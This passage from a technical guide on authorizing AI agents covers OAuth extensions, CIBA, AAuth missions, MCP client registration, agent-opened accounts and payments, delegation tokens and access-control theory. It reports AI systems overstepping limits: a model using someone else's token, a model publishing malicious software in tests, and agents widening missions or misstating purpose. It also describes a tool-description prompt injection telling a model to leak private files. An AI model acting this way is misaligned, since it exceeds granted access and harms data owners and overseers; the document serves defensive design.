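A scope such as "sales.totals.read" is only a label, so the head of sales can't see from it which years of data the agent is requesting or how long the access would last. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension published in 2023, lets a client send a structured description with a scope or in place of one. Each description has a type, which determines what else it can contain. The standard supplies common fields for the actions, the kinds of data, the location of the resource and the particular item. The owner of a database can define a type with more fields, such as one for a range of years.

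The extension has no common field for the reason behind a request, which users badly need when the request arrives late in a task. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant on Monday to plan a picnic. On Tuesday afternoon, the assistant finds a park and asks for permission to book parks and edit her calendar. By then the original instruction is no longer in view, and the request may look like phishing to Alice. Chen and colleagues call this "context collapse". Alice wants to know which park the assistant chose and whether there is a fee, but she can only grant or deny the request.

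The head of sales has even less to go on than Alice, because she never gave the instruction. SpruceID recommends that an agent that needs more access send a permission escalation request that makes sense on its own, so that somebody can review it later without having followed the task. For Maya's agent, such a request could look like this:

| Field | Content | Who vouches for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
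| Agent | The company's reporting agent | The system that issued the agent's credential |
| Acting for | Maya, analyst | The login session in which she set the task |
| Resource | Sales database | The database |
| Action | Read only | The authorization server, which will enforce it |
| Data | Yearly totals per customer for 2024 and 2025, without contact details | The authorization server and the database, which will enforce it |
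| End | Tuesday at noon | The authorization server, which will enforce it |
| Purpose | The customer review that Maya asked for on Monday afternoon | The agent |
| If refused | The review will go out without sales figures | The agent |

The last row is easy to leave out, but it lets the head of sales see what would happen if she refused. She might be happy for the review to go out without the figures. If the request said only "Sales access needed urgently for customer review", she couldn't judge that, and would be more likely to approve more access than the agent needs.

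The right-hand column shows which parts she can rely on. If the agent is wrong about the action or the data, the token still limits it to what she approved, but nothing similar limits it to the purpose.

### Reaching the person who decides

The authorization server applies its rules before asking a user to confirm anything. If it determines that the access needs a user's explicit confirmation, Kasselman and colleagues say it should either deny the request or obtain that confirmation. To obtain it, they point to Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID Foundation standard from 2021.

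CIBA separates the device that makes a request from the device on which a person approves it. A call-centre worker can use it, for example, to have a caller confirm her identity on her own phone. The client sends the authorization server the scope it wants and a hint about who the user is. It can add a short message for the user to see, and the request can also carry the structured details described above. The server gives the client a reference number and contacts the user. The client then learns the outcome in one of three ways:

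- In poll mode, the client keeps asking the server whether the user has decided, by default no more than once every five seconds.
- In ping mode, the server notifies the client at an address registered in advance, and the client collects the token.
- In push mode, the server sends the token itself to that address.

Polling suits an agent on a laptop, which usually has no address that a server can reach. But if the head of sales takes three hours to reply, polling every five seconds means 2,160 checks. Ping and push both avoid these repeated checks. Push also removes the separate request for the token, but it sends a live credential to the registered address, so a mistake with that address does more damage.

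Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that CIBA maps poorly onto confirmations in the middle of a task, because only the client, here the agent, can start the process. This causes little trouble when the database refuses the agent at the outset, since the agent then knows that it has to ask. But suppose the database accepts the query and finds halfway through that one customer's records are under a legal hold. CIBA gives the database no way to ask for a decision, so it has to abandon the query, and the agent may not know why. They say that this may need further specification work. AAuth's option of holding a call while the agent gets approval is one attempt to solve the problem.

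Maya's case is also difficult because CIBA treats the person who approves a request as the user whom the resulting token identifies. If the head of sales approves the request, the token is normally issued in her own name, and the log will again make it look as if the agent was working for her. The company can instead make her approval a condition for issuing a token in Maya's name, but it has to build that part itself.

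### Buttons, forms and hidden keys

Showing an "Approve" button in the agent's own window would be simpler, but Kasselman and colleagues don't count a click on it as authorization. They allow the button if the agent turns the click into a request to the authorization server, for instance through CIBA, before it accesses the protected data. The resource can then check the result without trusting the agent's account of what the user clicked.

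The same applies to elicitation, an MCP feature that lets an MCP server ask the user a question through the AI application. In form mode, the server sends a message and some fields, and the user can fill them in, decline or dismiss the form. This is a sensible way to ask Maya whether she wants calendar years or financial years. The November 2025 version forbids servers from using forms to ask for passwords, keys or access tokens, because the answers pass through the application. For those, the server sends a web address, and the user deals with the website directly in her browser. A tool that needs access to Maya's account at another service can get it this way without her password reaching the agent. Elicitation doesn't authorize the application to use the MCP server; that still requires the OAuth procedure.

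Kasselman and colleagues prohibit showing credentials to the language model, so the agent program stores the new token when it arrives and notifies the model only that it can now read yearly totals until noon on Tuesday. When the model requests the query, the program attaches the token and returns the figures to the model.

This protects the token from theft but doesn't stop the model from misusing it. A manipulated model can still use the program to fetch every total and email the results to a stranger. The separation also fails if the model can run any command on the computer where the program keeps its credentials, because it can then look for them. This happened in Anthropic's GitHub case, where a model doing ordinary work found and used somebody else's token. An agent with that much freedom needs its credentials kept on another machine, or at least behind a service that attaches them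 to approved calls without revealing them to the agent.

### Recording the purpose in advance

Kasselman and colleagues don't specify how a plain-language mission becomes a list of permissions, so an authorization server that follows their draft may receive a request for sales totals without any information about the task that led to it. Several proposals are meant to give the server that context.

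In AAuth, an agent can attach a justification to its request for a token. The request goes to a *person server*, which represents the person or organisation the agent works for. The person can ask questions through the server before deciding. If asked why it needs individual orders, the agent can explain, narrow its request or withdraw it. Hardt recommends a limit of five rounds. This would solve Alice's problem with the park if the agent answers her honestly.

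In AAuth, an agent can also propose a *mission*, a description of its task that the person can edit before approving. The person server computes a hash of the approved mission, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. Tokens issued for the task carry this hash, so an auditor can later prove which wording the person approved. The server also logs the agent's requests and checks each new one against the mission and the log. If Maya approved "a customer review using yearly sales totals", a request for the totals fits the mission, but the server can refuse a request for the sales staff's salaries or ask her about it.

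A mission can also have an end date, which limits every token the person server issues under it. If the work finishes early, the agent can propose closing the mission, but the person must agree. This partly solves the problem of agents renewing tokens after their work is done. However, if a mission has no end date and the agent never proposes closing it, the agent can carry on until somebody notices.

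The person server acts only for Maya, so AAuth also allows for an *access server*, which applies the policy of the resource owner, here the head of sales. The person server decides whether the request fits what Maya approved, and the access server decides whether the sales department allows it. Inside one company, a single server can do both jobs. AAuth suits Maya's case better than CIBA because it also works when the person who set the task doesn't control the data.

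The hash shows which mission a token belongs to, but whether "customer review" covers individual orders is still a matter of judgment. Hardt acknowledges these limits. A mission's list of approved resources records what the person agreed to at the start, but it doesn't prevent the agent from seeking others. The protocol also doesn't enforce the mission's list of approved tools.

Confusingly, several documents use the name AAuth. In April, *AAuth Mission* (Hardt, 2026) described missions as a separate layer run by a "Mission Authority". By September, the main protocol included missions and gave the Mission Authority's role to the person server. A 2025 draft by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White also uses the name, for an OAuth extension aimed at agents that people reach by phone or text message.

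Karl McGuinness had argued that authorization for agents needs an approved mission above individual tokens, an idea called mission-bound authorization. Tokens expire and the agent replaces them, but the authority to do the task has to persist somewhere. In *AAuth now has a mission layer*, he withdraws his earlier criticism that AAuth had no clear place for this authority. Those who prefer to build on OAuth still have to find a place for it.

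SpruceID would give agents a lasting identity and short-lived permissions for each task or session, so an escalation request has to carry the context that an AAuth server would find in its log. This makes each request longer, but an approver doesn't need access to the agent's history to understand it. SpruceID would also let another agent approve a request, if a human has authorised that agent to make such decisions. The company sells the kind of digital credentials its proposal relies on, which may explain why it finds OAuth so cumbersome but doesn't make the proposal wrong.

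Some actions never reach a server that could refuse them. Chen and colleagues describe a desktop agent that is supposed to clear out a downloads folder but also tries to delete system files. OAuth doesn't govern files on a laptop, and developers often install such agents with far more access than they need. AAuth lets an agent ask its person server before it writes a file or sends a message, but this only works if the agent's own program obeys the answer. The operating system's permissions protect local files more reliably.

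### Whether a stated reason is worth anything

All these proposals face the objection that the agent writes its own reason and benefits if the approver believes it. An agent that wants the figures for some other purpose can still write "customer review". It may also be wrong without lying, for example if a hidden instruction in a document has led it to believe that the review requires the sales database.

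Hardt responds by requiring the consent screen to show which statements come from the resource and which come from the agent. If the resource has described an operation, the server must not base its decision only on the agent's description of it. This catches an agent that describes deleting records as tidying them up. It doesn't help with purpose, because the sales database can describe what a permission allows but not what the agent will do with the figures.

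A stronger reply is to take the purpose from a source other than the agent. Maya gave her instruction while logged in, so the system could store it and show the head of sales her words beside the agent's summary. Chen and colleagues note that OAuth has no standard way to pass on this kind of verifiable context. Even with Maya's words, the head of sales would know that the review exists but not whether it needs sales figures.

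The agent's stated reason matters less when the grant is narrow. If the token covers only yearly totals until noon on Tuesday, that is all the access a dishonest agent gets. It could still send the totals to a competitor, so the head of sales should ask herself whether she would accept the access if the reason turned out to be false. She might for yearly totals without contact details, but probably not for the full customer list, so the agent's explanation shouldn't be what persuades her to grant access to the list.

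The agent's stated reason is still worth recording, because people can compare it with what the agent does. If an agent asks for totals to write a review and then fetches them every hour through the night, investigators can ask why the review needed so many requests.

However, comparing one request at a time can miss a gradual expansion, in which an agent gets easy approval for a modest mission and then widens it in steps that each look harmless. Hardt acknowledges this risk and recommends that the person server show the original mission and all accepted changes whenever the agent proposes another change. He adds that an agent could do the same through a series of separate missions, so a rule about updates can't prevent it entirely.

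### One confirmation for one request

Vuppala's design, which he describes in Biometric Update, relies much less on the agent's explanation. His example is Emily, an employee who asks an assistant to get her access to a dashboard. The system takes her identity from her login and finds the dashboard in a catalogue of dashboards she is permitted to know about. It checks that she is allowed to request access, then the agent shows her exactly what it will submit. When she confirms, the system records the agent, her account, the dashboard, and one permitted action, which is to submit a single request for viewing access.

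Emily's permission expires if the agent doesn't use it. The system that receives the request compares it with the record and accepts it only once. If the connection fails and the agent resends the same request, it gets back the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. A different dashboard or a higher level of access requires a new confirmation from Emily.

The agent must not be able to confirm its own request. Vuppala accepts an ordinary login session for routine requests, but for riskier ones he wants something the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a passkey or a biometric check that a live person is present. The record should also include what Emily saw when she agreed. Otherwise an agent could show her one request and submit another.

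Emily's confirmation only allows the agent to ask. Someone with authority over the dashboard must then approve the request before a separate service makes the change. That service takes the details from the approved record and ignores anything the agent says about them. It also checks that Emily is still eligible and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard. In Maya's company, checking the approver's authority would have caught the database administrator who said yes without the right to.

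Vuppala then has the agent check whether Emily can open the dashboard, since a missing licence can block her even after approval. He suggests testing the design by running the same request three times. In the first run, the approval goes through normally. In the second, the agent tries to grant the access directly, and the application should refuse and leave Emily's permissions unchanged. In the third, the connection fails after the system has saved the request, and a retry should leave exactly one request on record.

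The design's precision leads to interruptions. Once Maya's agent has the sales totals, it still needs the customers' names from the billing system, which requires another confirmation, this time from Maya at home. A rule that approves read-only access to customer names would spare her the interruption, but it would also let the agent read them on nights when they aren't needed for a review.

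## Registering with new services and adding tools

The company's own systems already had a record of Maya's agent when it asked for sales figures, but the outside service that sells spending estimates does not. To use that service, the agent needs an identifier the service will accept, and probably an account in somebody's name and a way to pay. An agent can often get the identifier without anyone at its company noticing. Setting up the account and payment usually involves a person, though not always one authorized to agree to them.

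### Registration without a developer

Filling in a web form for each program works when a developer knows in advance which services the program will use. It becomes impractical when any AI application might connect to any of thousands of MCP servers. Richer, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Dynamic Client Registration Protocol*, describe how a program can register itself:

1. The program sends a description of itself to the service's registration address. It usually gives its name and the addresses to which a user's browser should return after approval. It can add a logo, public keys, the scopes it may want later, and contact details for the people responsible for it.
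2. The authorization server checks the description and replaces or rejects any part it doesn't accept.
3. The server returns a client identifier and the description it has recorded. It may also issue a client secret, which works like a password for the program, along with the secret's expiry time.

Maya's agent should read the server's reply before going on. If it registered to read and export data but the server recorded only reading, a later export will probably fail.

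A server can restrict registration to programs that present an initial access token, which a developer typically gets by signing up on the service's website. But this brings back the manual step the protocol was meant to remove. For compatibility, Richer and colleagues recommend that servers also accept registrations without a token, perhaps limiting how many they take at once.

If the data service follows that recommendation, anyone can send it the name and logo of Maya's company and get back a valid identifier. The contact details are optional, and a stranger can invent them. A program that registers again normally gets a new identifier, so the service can't easily distinguish a thousand companies from one program that loses its identifier whenever it restarts. Richer and colleagues anticipated this problem in programs that run inside a browser and have nowhere to store an identifier, and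 they suggest letting old registrations expire. South is more worried about deliberate abuse, in which an attacker floods the service with registrations and leaves no record of who made them.

Anonymous registration matters less when a user still has to log in and approve the access, because the service can then at least identify her. But she decides partly by the name and logo on the screen, which an impostor can copy. Richer and colleagues therefore suggest warning users about newly registered programs and checking whether the logo comes from the same website as the address the browser will return to. When an agent acts on its own behalf, no user takes part, and the service has only the agent's description of itself.

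The program can also present a *software statement*, a description of the program that a third party has signed. An industry body might sign one for each product it has reviewed. The server can then detect a false name in the registration. But developers typically ship the same statement with every copy of a product, so anyone who has a copy can present it. Richer and colleagues warn that a software statement usually isn't enough to fully identify a program.

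### A web address as an identifier

*OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026) proposes an alternative in which the program doesn't register. The developer publishes the program's description at a secure web address, and that address serves as the client identifier. The proposal is an Internet Engineering Task Force working group draft that reached version 02 in July 2026.

Maya's company could publish such a document on its own website. The agent would give the document's address to the data service's authorization server, which would fetch the document and check that the identifier inside matches the address exactly. The server would also check that the return address in the agent's request is on the document's list. It would then show the user the program's name and the website that hosts the document, and ask for her approval. An address supplied by a stranger might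 lead to a machine inside the service's private network, so Parecki and Smith forbid servers to fetch internal addresses.

A successful check proves that whoever published the document controlled that web address. An impostor can copy the company's name and logo, but the document will be on a different website, so Parecki and Smith recommend showing users the website's name. They also suggest an extra warning for the first 100 people who approve a new client, or when the website's domain name was registered recently.

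The check doesn't prove that the program making the request is the one described in the document, because the document's address is public and any program can present it. If the listed return addresses all belong to the company's website, an impostor won't receive the authorization code. The list helps much less if the code goes back to the user's computer, as in the example document in Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), because another program on that computer might intercept it. The company can better defend against impostors by publishing a public key in the document and having the agent sign its requests with the matching private key. Parecki and Smith recommend this for any client that can keep a private key safe.

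Even a signed request may identify only a product. If the vendor of the reporting agent hosts one document for all its customers, the request shows the data service which vendor made the agent but not which company is running it. South considers such a document insufficient as an agent's identity. Kasselman and colleagues require each agent to have exactly one identifier of its own, with a credential that proves the agent controls it. The company could come closer to meeting this requirement by publishing a separate document and key for each of its agents.

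The identifier also depends on the company keeping its domain name. If the domain expires, the next owner can publish a new document at the old address and take over the agent's identity. If the company moves the document to a new address, services will treat the agent as a stranger and users may have to approve it again. Parecki and Smith let a server revoke a client's tokens when its keys change, but careful companies change their keys regularly, so a server that always did this would revoke the tokens of clients that follow good practice.

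A fraudster can buy a domain name and publish a valid document. Unlike an anonymous registration, the document gives investigators somewhere to start, but the domain owner's name may be false or hidden.

MCP now prefers these documents to Dynamic Client Registration. The November 2025 version of the protocol recommended them and left the older method optional (Model Context Protocol, 2025). In the July 2026 version, MCP's maintainers formally deprecated Dynamic Client Registration. It still works, but they plan to remove it in a future version, under a policy that gives developers at least twelve months' notice (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An application should first use any identifier it has from registering with the server in advance. If it has none, it should try a metadata document, then Dynamic Client Registration, and as a last resort ask the user to enter the details.

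The proposal that brought the documents into Model Context Protocol gives the reason: "Trust flows from the client's domain, not prior registration". Relying on a domain suits a software company with a permanent website much better than a student testing an agent on her laptop. An authorization server can host documents for developers like her, but Parecki and Smith say it should then clearly mark their programs, because the developers haven't shown that they control a website.

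They expect many businesses to use the documents without letting strangers in. A company can approve a list of addresses beforehand and refuse the rest. It would also have been simplest for Maya if somebody at her company had already arranged an identifier with the data service. The agent then wouldn't have had to introduce itself at seven in the evening.

### When neither side knows the other

A metadata document gives the service some information about the agent, but Maya's company learns nothing about the service from it. A secure connection confirms which website the agent has reached, but not whether that website sells good estimates or keeps a copy of every customer's name it receives.

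Security engineers have long handled this situation with a compromise called trust on first use. A program accepts an unfamiliar key the first time it connects to a service, stores the key, and raises an alarm if the service later presents a different one. This catches someone who takes over the service later, but if the service was dishonest from the start, the program will keep trusting it.

A registry, or directory of tools, can make it a little safer for an agent to connect to a tool for the first time. The MCP project runs one that requires publishers to show they control the account or domain name under which they list a tool. As with metadata documents, this establishes who controls the name but not whether the tool is any good. A company can add its own review and let its agents use only the tools that pass.

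The risks depend on what an agent does with the registry. An agent that only looks for a tool may choose badly, since it relies largely on the publishers' own descriptions, and a fraudulent tool can have almost the same name as a legitimate one. The agent may also disclose information in its search query. For example, searching for "spending estimates" followed by a list of customers reveals their names before the agent has chosen a supplier.

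Connecting to a tool is more dangerous because the tool's description reaches the model, which may follow instructions in it before using the tool. Kasselman and colleagues list tool descriptions among the material that an agent program may pass to its model. In 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated the risk with a tool that added two numbers. Its description contained instructions for the model to read private files on the user's computer and pass their contents to the tool as an extra input. A user who saw only that the tool added numbers would have had no reason to object.

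Milder cases are harder to classify. The data service's description might contain the instruction "include the full customer record for accurate matching". This could be a trick to collect data, or honest advice from someone who never considered that the records are confidential. Either way, the company should send the tool only the fields that somebody has approved.

The publisher can also change a tool's description after the company has reviewed it. An agent program can guard against this by storing a fingerprint of the approved text and asking for a new review if the text changes. The fingerprint won't reveal a change in what the tool does with the data if the description stays the same, so the company has to rely on limiting what the tool can reach.

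An agent that publishes a tool also puts other people at risk. The malicious software that Claude Mythos 5 published during Anthropic's tests is an extreme example, but an honest agent could do harm too. If Maya's agent wrote a tool for looking up customers and listed it in a public registry, the tool might contain the company's key or answer questions from anyone who called it. Few tasks require an agent to publish anything, so it makes sense to withhold the ability by default.

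### Opening an account and paying

A service uses a client identifier to recognize which program is calling, and an account to record who has agreed to its terms and who owes it money. Many free services require only the identifier, so an agent can use them without an account. A company that sells data will normally want an account too, so that it has a customer to bill.

In April 2026, the cloud company Cloudflare and the payments company Stripe launched a scheme that lets coding agents open Cloudflare accounts and buy services for their users. Cloudflare (2026) explains that an agent needs an account, a way to pay and an API token (a key for controlling the service from a program) before it can put software online, and that people used to arrange all three. Under the scheme, the agent first looks up what is available, according to Neowin's *AI agents can now provision Cloudflare on behalf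 of their users*. sysdesign-wiki's *Agents can now create Cloudflare accounts, buy domains, and deploy* (2026), a third-party summary, describes Stripe as vouching for the user's identity and passing on a payment token. The agent can then start a paid subscription, register a domain name and receive its API token without the user having to open Cloudflare's website or type in a card number. The scheme runs through Stripe Projects, which was still in open beta when InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* (2026) covered the launch.

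Cloudflare also advertises that agents can now "be Cloudflare customers", though its longer announcement more carefully describes agents acting on behalf of their users. The difference matters if a bill goes unpaid. Stripe vouches for a human user, and Neowin reports that humans still step in to accept the terms of service, so the customer is really the user, and the agent handles the registration.

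This arrangement suits a solo developer fairly well, because she is the user, pays the bill and can accept the terms. An employee such as Maya may be able to complete every step without having the right to commit her employer.

Doolpa's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Open Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* (2026) reports a default spending limit of $100 a month for each provider, so an agent that signs up with ten providers could spend $1,000 a month. A company would therefore need an overall limit too. Spending limits also don't cover other kinds of commitment, such as agreeing to let the provider keep the data it receives.

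KYAPay, which the payments company Skyfire introduced in 2025, is meant to work with many sellers. "KYA" stands for "know your agent", after banks' "know your customer" checks. An issuer checks who is behind an agent and gives the agent a signed token, which can carry both that identity and permission to take a payment. The agent shows the token to the seller, which verifies the issuer's signature and checks that the token is meant for it and hasn't expired. The seller can then open an account and charge for the service. Tokens can also be issued for identity alone or payment alone.

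A token that combines identity and payment has an advantage over a card number, which a seller can charge without learning whether an agent or a person is using it. The seller gets the customer's identity and the money from the same source, so a fraudster can't easily attach a stolen card to an invented company. But the identity is only as reliable as the issuer's checks. The token also reduces the buyer's privacy, because the seller of a ten-cent report may learn exactly who wanted it. And a valid payment shows that somebody made the money available, but not that the company agreed to this purchase on these terms.

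### Accounts that a person claims later

Some services let an agent register before a human claims it. The best-known example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. An agent read the site's instructions, submitted a name and a short description, and received an API key and a link for its owner. The owner used the link to claim the agent, posting a verification code on the social network X.

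The claim is an easy way to connect an agent to a person, but it proves only that somebody could post from a particular X account. That account might be under a false name, or the agent might be able to operate it and so claim itself. Services that confirm new customers by email have the same problem, since an agent with access to Maya's inbox can click the confirmation link.

Moltbook's security was a worse failure than its claiming process. In February 2026, the security company Wiz reported that a misconfigured database had exposed about 1.5 million API keys. Anyone who found a key could post as the agent it belonged to, so a stranger might have written posts attributed to an agent with a genuine owner. Moltbook fixed the database soon after Wiz contacted the company. Wiz also found that about 17,000 people owned the roughly 1.5 million registered agents, an average of about 88 each, and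 that nothing stopped one person from registering huge numbers of agents with a simple script. The site also didn't check whether an "agent" was an AI system.

An exposed database can ruin any sign-up process, so the leak isn't an argument against letting people claim accounts later. The number of agents per owner is more relevant. If claiming an agent takes only one post on X, an owner willing to post many times can claim many agents, and the service has no one to pursue for damages. This may be tolerable for a social network, but a service that handles money or confidential data should do more. For example, it could show unclaimed accounts only sample data and close them if no one claims them within a few days.

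### From the registry to the first query

If the data service supports metadata documents and signed identity tokens, Maya's agent could now register with it as follows. At each step, the company or the service could link a particular person to the account.

| What the agent does | Who could be attached to the account |
| --- | --- |
| Chooses the service from the company's list of approved tools | The employee who approved the service for that list |
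| Presents a metadata document from the company's website and signs the request | The employee responsible for the reporting agent |
| Opens an account with a token that identifies the agent and Maya | Maya, through the login session in which she set the task |
| Forwards the terms of service and waits | A manager who can sign for the company |
| Presents a payment token with a limit of $50 | The employee whose budget it comes from |
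| Sends the first customer names | The employee who decided that the names may leave the company |
| Sends the service's claim link to a company address | The manager who will own the account from then on |

One person could fill several of these roles, but the agent shouldn't assume Maya fills them all just because hers is the name it has. Her login shows that she asked for a review, not that she agreed to buy anything. She went home at six, but the agent could use CIBA to send an approval request to her phone. Her answer still wouldn't settle the terms of service or the use of customers' names, because neither decision is hers.

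The manager who can sign for the company is probably at home as well. If she has already approved this supplier for purchases up to $50, and somebody has approved sending the customers' names, the agent can finish the registration and run its queries that evening. Otherwise it can find the service, read the terms, and prepare an application for her to consider in the morning. It shouldn't accept the terms provisionally, hoping she will agree, because closing the account the next day wouldn't recover the names it had already sent.

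## Delegation between agents and how far permissions can spread

Suppose the head of sales approves the reporting agent's request, and the agent receives a token for yearly totals that lasts until noon on Tuesday. It then asks a data agent to collect the figures, and the data agent asks a query agent to fetch them from the sales database. The head of sales approved access for one agent, and now three are using it. The company can fairly easily guarantee that the other two can't do more in the database than she allowed, but it is much harder to say where the figures could end up.

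### A token that names the user and the agent

OAuth tokens are often JSON Web Tokens, which are signed lists of statements called claims. The reporting agent's token might contain these claims, in simplified form:

```
{
  "sub": "maya",
  "act": { "sub": "reporting-agent" },
  "scope": "sales.totals.read",
  "exp": "Tuesday 12:00"
}
```

The token's "sub" claim (for "subject") identifies the user the agent works for, and its "act" claim (for "actor") identifies the agent. Without "act", this would be an impersonation token.

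The other agents can get their tokens through Token Exchange, the OAuth extension by Jones and colleagues:

1. The reporting agent sends the data agent the job, along with its own token.
2. The data agent presents that token to the authorization server, together with a token that proves its own identity, and asks for the scope it needs.
3. The server checks both tokens, applies the company's rules, and issues a new token with the data agent as the actor. The reporting agent moves one level down.
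4. The data agent passes the job and the new token to the query agent, which makes the same kind of exchange.

The query agent then shows the database this token:

```
{
  "sub": "maya",
  "act": {
    "sub": "query-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "data-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "reporting-agent" }
    }
  },
  "scope": "sales.totals.read",
  "exp": "Monday 21:00"
}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, and the most deeply nested is the earliest. A token can also carry a "may_act" claim, which states who may act for the user, so the server can reject agents that aren't authorized to use the token. Jones and colleagues warn that if a server doesn't authenticate the agents making exchanges, anyone with a stolen token can trade it for others.

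Jones and colleagues call the earlier actors in the list "informational only" and forbid the database to consider them when it decides on access. The database therefore may not refuse a token merely because it passed through the data agent. If the security team distrusts that agent, it has to stop the exchange at the authorization server. The extension also allows the server to issue a narrower token at each exchange but doesn't require it to.

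Several drafts try to fill these gaps. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* that "act" records who took part but not what limits applied at each step, and that the authorization server alone writes the record. Their draft (version 00, June 2026) adds a signed entry for each handover, which the delegating agent can also sign. If the company uses both signatures, neither the server nor the agent can invent a handover alone. Each scope must be equal to or narrower than the one before. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) object in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (version 01, June 2026) that Token Exchange has no common rules for preserving or checking the path. They define six ways to do so, which disclose different amounts of information.

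*AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, a companion draft by Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), warns that tokens with longer records can exceed the space that web servers allow for them, and that a full chain can show the service at the end of it how an organisation works.

### Narrowing a token without asking

An agent that hands out fifty small jobs through Token Exchange needs to make about fifty requests to the authorization server, and they all fail if the server is down. An ordinary signed token can't be edited, so the easy alternative is to give every helper the whole token. *CAPMAS* (2026), a design for passing privileges between agents, gives an example in which agents that need only project data also get access to personnel records this way.

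Macaroons, which researchers at Google and elsewhere introduced in 2014, let any holder add restrictions to a token without contacting the issuer. They rely on a function called HMAC, which turns a key and a piece of text into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key, or work backwards from the code to the key. If K is the issuer's secret key, the codes might be:

s₀ = HMAC(K, "sales token 17")

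s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "yearly totals only")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "before Monday 21:00")

Each code is the key for the next. The data agent gives the query agent the three pieces of text and s₂, but not s₁. The query agent can add a restriction by computing s₃, but it can't remove the time limit without s₁. The database, which holds K, recomputes the sequence and checks that the last code matches and that every restriction holds. In an example from *CAPMAS*, one agent limits a macaroon to project data, and the next limits it to reading.

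Biscuits work similarly, but they use public-key signatures and express restrictions in a small logic language. Anyone with the issuer's public key can check a Biscuit, whereas checking a macaroon requires the secret key, which can also be used to forge one. This risk matters a great deal between companies, but hardly at all when the database issues macaroons for its own data.

| | Token Exchange | Macaroon | Biscuit |
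| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who narrows the token | The authorization server | Any holder | Any holder |
| Contact with the issuer at each handover | Yes | No | No |
| What the database needs to check it | The server's public key, or an answer from the server | The secret key | The issuer's public key |
| Whether it names the agents | Yes, if the server includes them | Only if somebody adds that as a restriction | Only if somebody adds that information |

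South adds that Token Exchange keeps policy in one place but is slower, and that a token is harder to withdraw once agents have narrowed it and passed it on offline. Token Exchange is probably the better choice for three agents inside one company, since two short delays don't matter to Maya. Offline narrowing makes more sense for large groups of short-lived helpers, or for machines that can't always reach the server.

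Newer designs try to add names to offline tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, version 03, July 2026) ties a token to an agent's cryptographic key and lets that agent sign a narrower token for another agent's key. *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for agents from different organisations, describes a rival, the Agent Identity Protocol, which combines identity and narrowed permissions in a chain that agents can only add to. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a restriction in any format works only if the service checking it can interpret it. For example, a database can enforce "before Monday 21:00" but not "only for Maya's review".

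### Attenuation as a rule

All these designs aim at the same rule. Attenuation means that each agent's rights are a subset of its delegator's. Write R₁ for the set of things the first grant allows, where each item specifies an action, the data and the time. Write R₂ for what the second agent in the chain receives, and so on. The rule is:

Rₙ₊₁ ⊆ Rₙ for every n

It follows by induction that no agent in the chain exceeds the first grant, R₁. The first agent has exactly R₁, so the claim holds for it. If Rₙ ⊆ R₁ for agent n, then Rₙ₊₁ ⊆ R₁ as well, because the rule ensures that Rₙ₊₁ ⊆ Rₙ. The claim therefore holds for every agent, however long the chain is.

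The proof doesn't depend on how the agents behave. Even a hostile query agent, or one controlled by a hostile document, couldn't use this chain to read individual orders. But something has to enforce the rule, and in *AgentCap* (2026), another token design for agents, the verifier works back from the last token to the first, checking at each step that the signature is valid, that the rights haven't widened, and that nobody has revoked the grant.

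The rule also works only if someone can tell whether one set of rights contains another. This is easy for lists of scopes, but Liu and colleagues also allow policies written as small programs, such as "allow adding to the cart if the amount is at most 50", which are harder to compare. Macaroons don't need this comparison, because adding a condition to one can only reduce what it permits. *InterSAGE* similarly computes each agent's rights as the overlap between its delegator's rights and the new limits.

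*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes narrowing permissions at each step as a design intuition shared by a few early sources, not yet a settled consensus. The proof is sound, but it covers only rights that arrive through one chain. The query agent may also have its own account or a token from another user. Agents can ask for new rights, administrators can write new rules, and some agents can create other agents. Whether a right could eventually reach a particular agent depends on all of these.

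### The access matrix and an unanswerable question

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied how far permissions can spread in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). Their model is a table called the access matrix, with a row for each subject (a person or program that can act) and a column for each object. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object.

| | Sales database | Company website |
| --- | --- | --- |
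| Head of sales | own, read | |
| Reporting agent | read | |
| Web agent | | publish |

Commands change the table. Each command has conditions and effects, as in "if x owns d, give y the right to read d". A command can add or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or object. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman then asked the *safety question*, which is whether, given a starting table and a set of commands, any sequence of those commands could put a certain right in a cell that didn't have it. The company, for example, might ask whether the web agent could ever get "read" on the sales database.

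They proved that this question is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every table and every set of commands. The proof builds a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, inside the table. Each square of the machine's tape becomes a subject, and the symbol on the square becomes a right that the subject has over itself. The commands imitate the machine's steps and create a new subject whenever the machine needs more tape. A particular right appears only if the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that always answered the safety question correctly could therefore tell whether any program will halt, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

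The proof relies on commands that can create subjects or objects. Without them, the table has a fixed size and only finitely many possible contents, so a computer could in principle try them all, though in the worst case this would take far too long. The question also becomes decidable if each command makes only one change, but real systems often need commands that do more, such as creating a file and assigning its owner in a single step.

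### A model with an easy answer

The take-grant model, which computer scientists developed in the same period, gives up some of this generality. It represents subjects and objects as points, with arrows for rights. Besides ordinary rights such as "read", it has two special ones:

- If x has *take* over y, x can acquire any right that y has.
- If x has *grant* over y, x can give y any right that x has.

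A subject can also create a new point, giving itself any rights over that point, and can give up rights it holds. Lipton and Snyder, in *A Linear Time Algorithm for Deciding Subject Security* (1977), showed that a computer can decide whether a right can reach a subject x in time proportional to the size of the graph. When every point is a subject, the right can reach x if some subject already has it and a path of take and grant arrows connects that subject to x, whichever way the arrows point.

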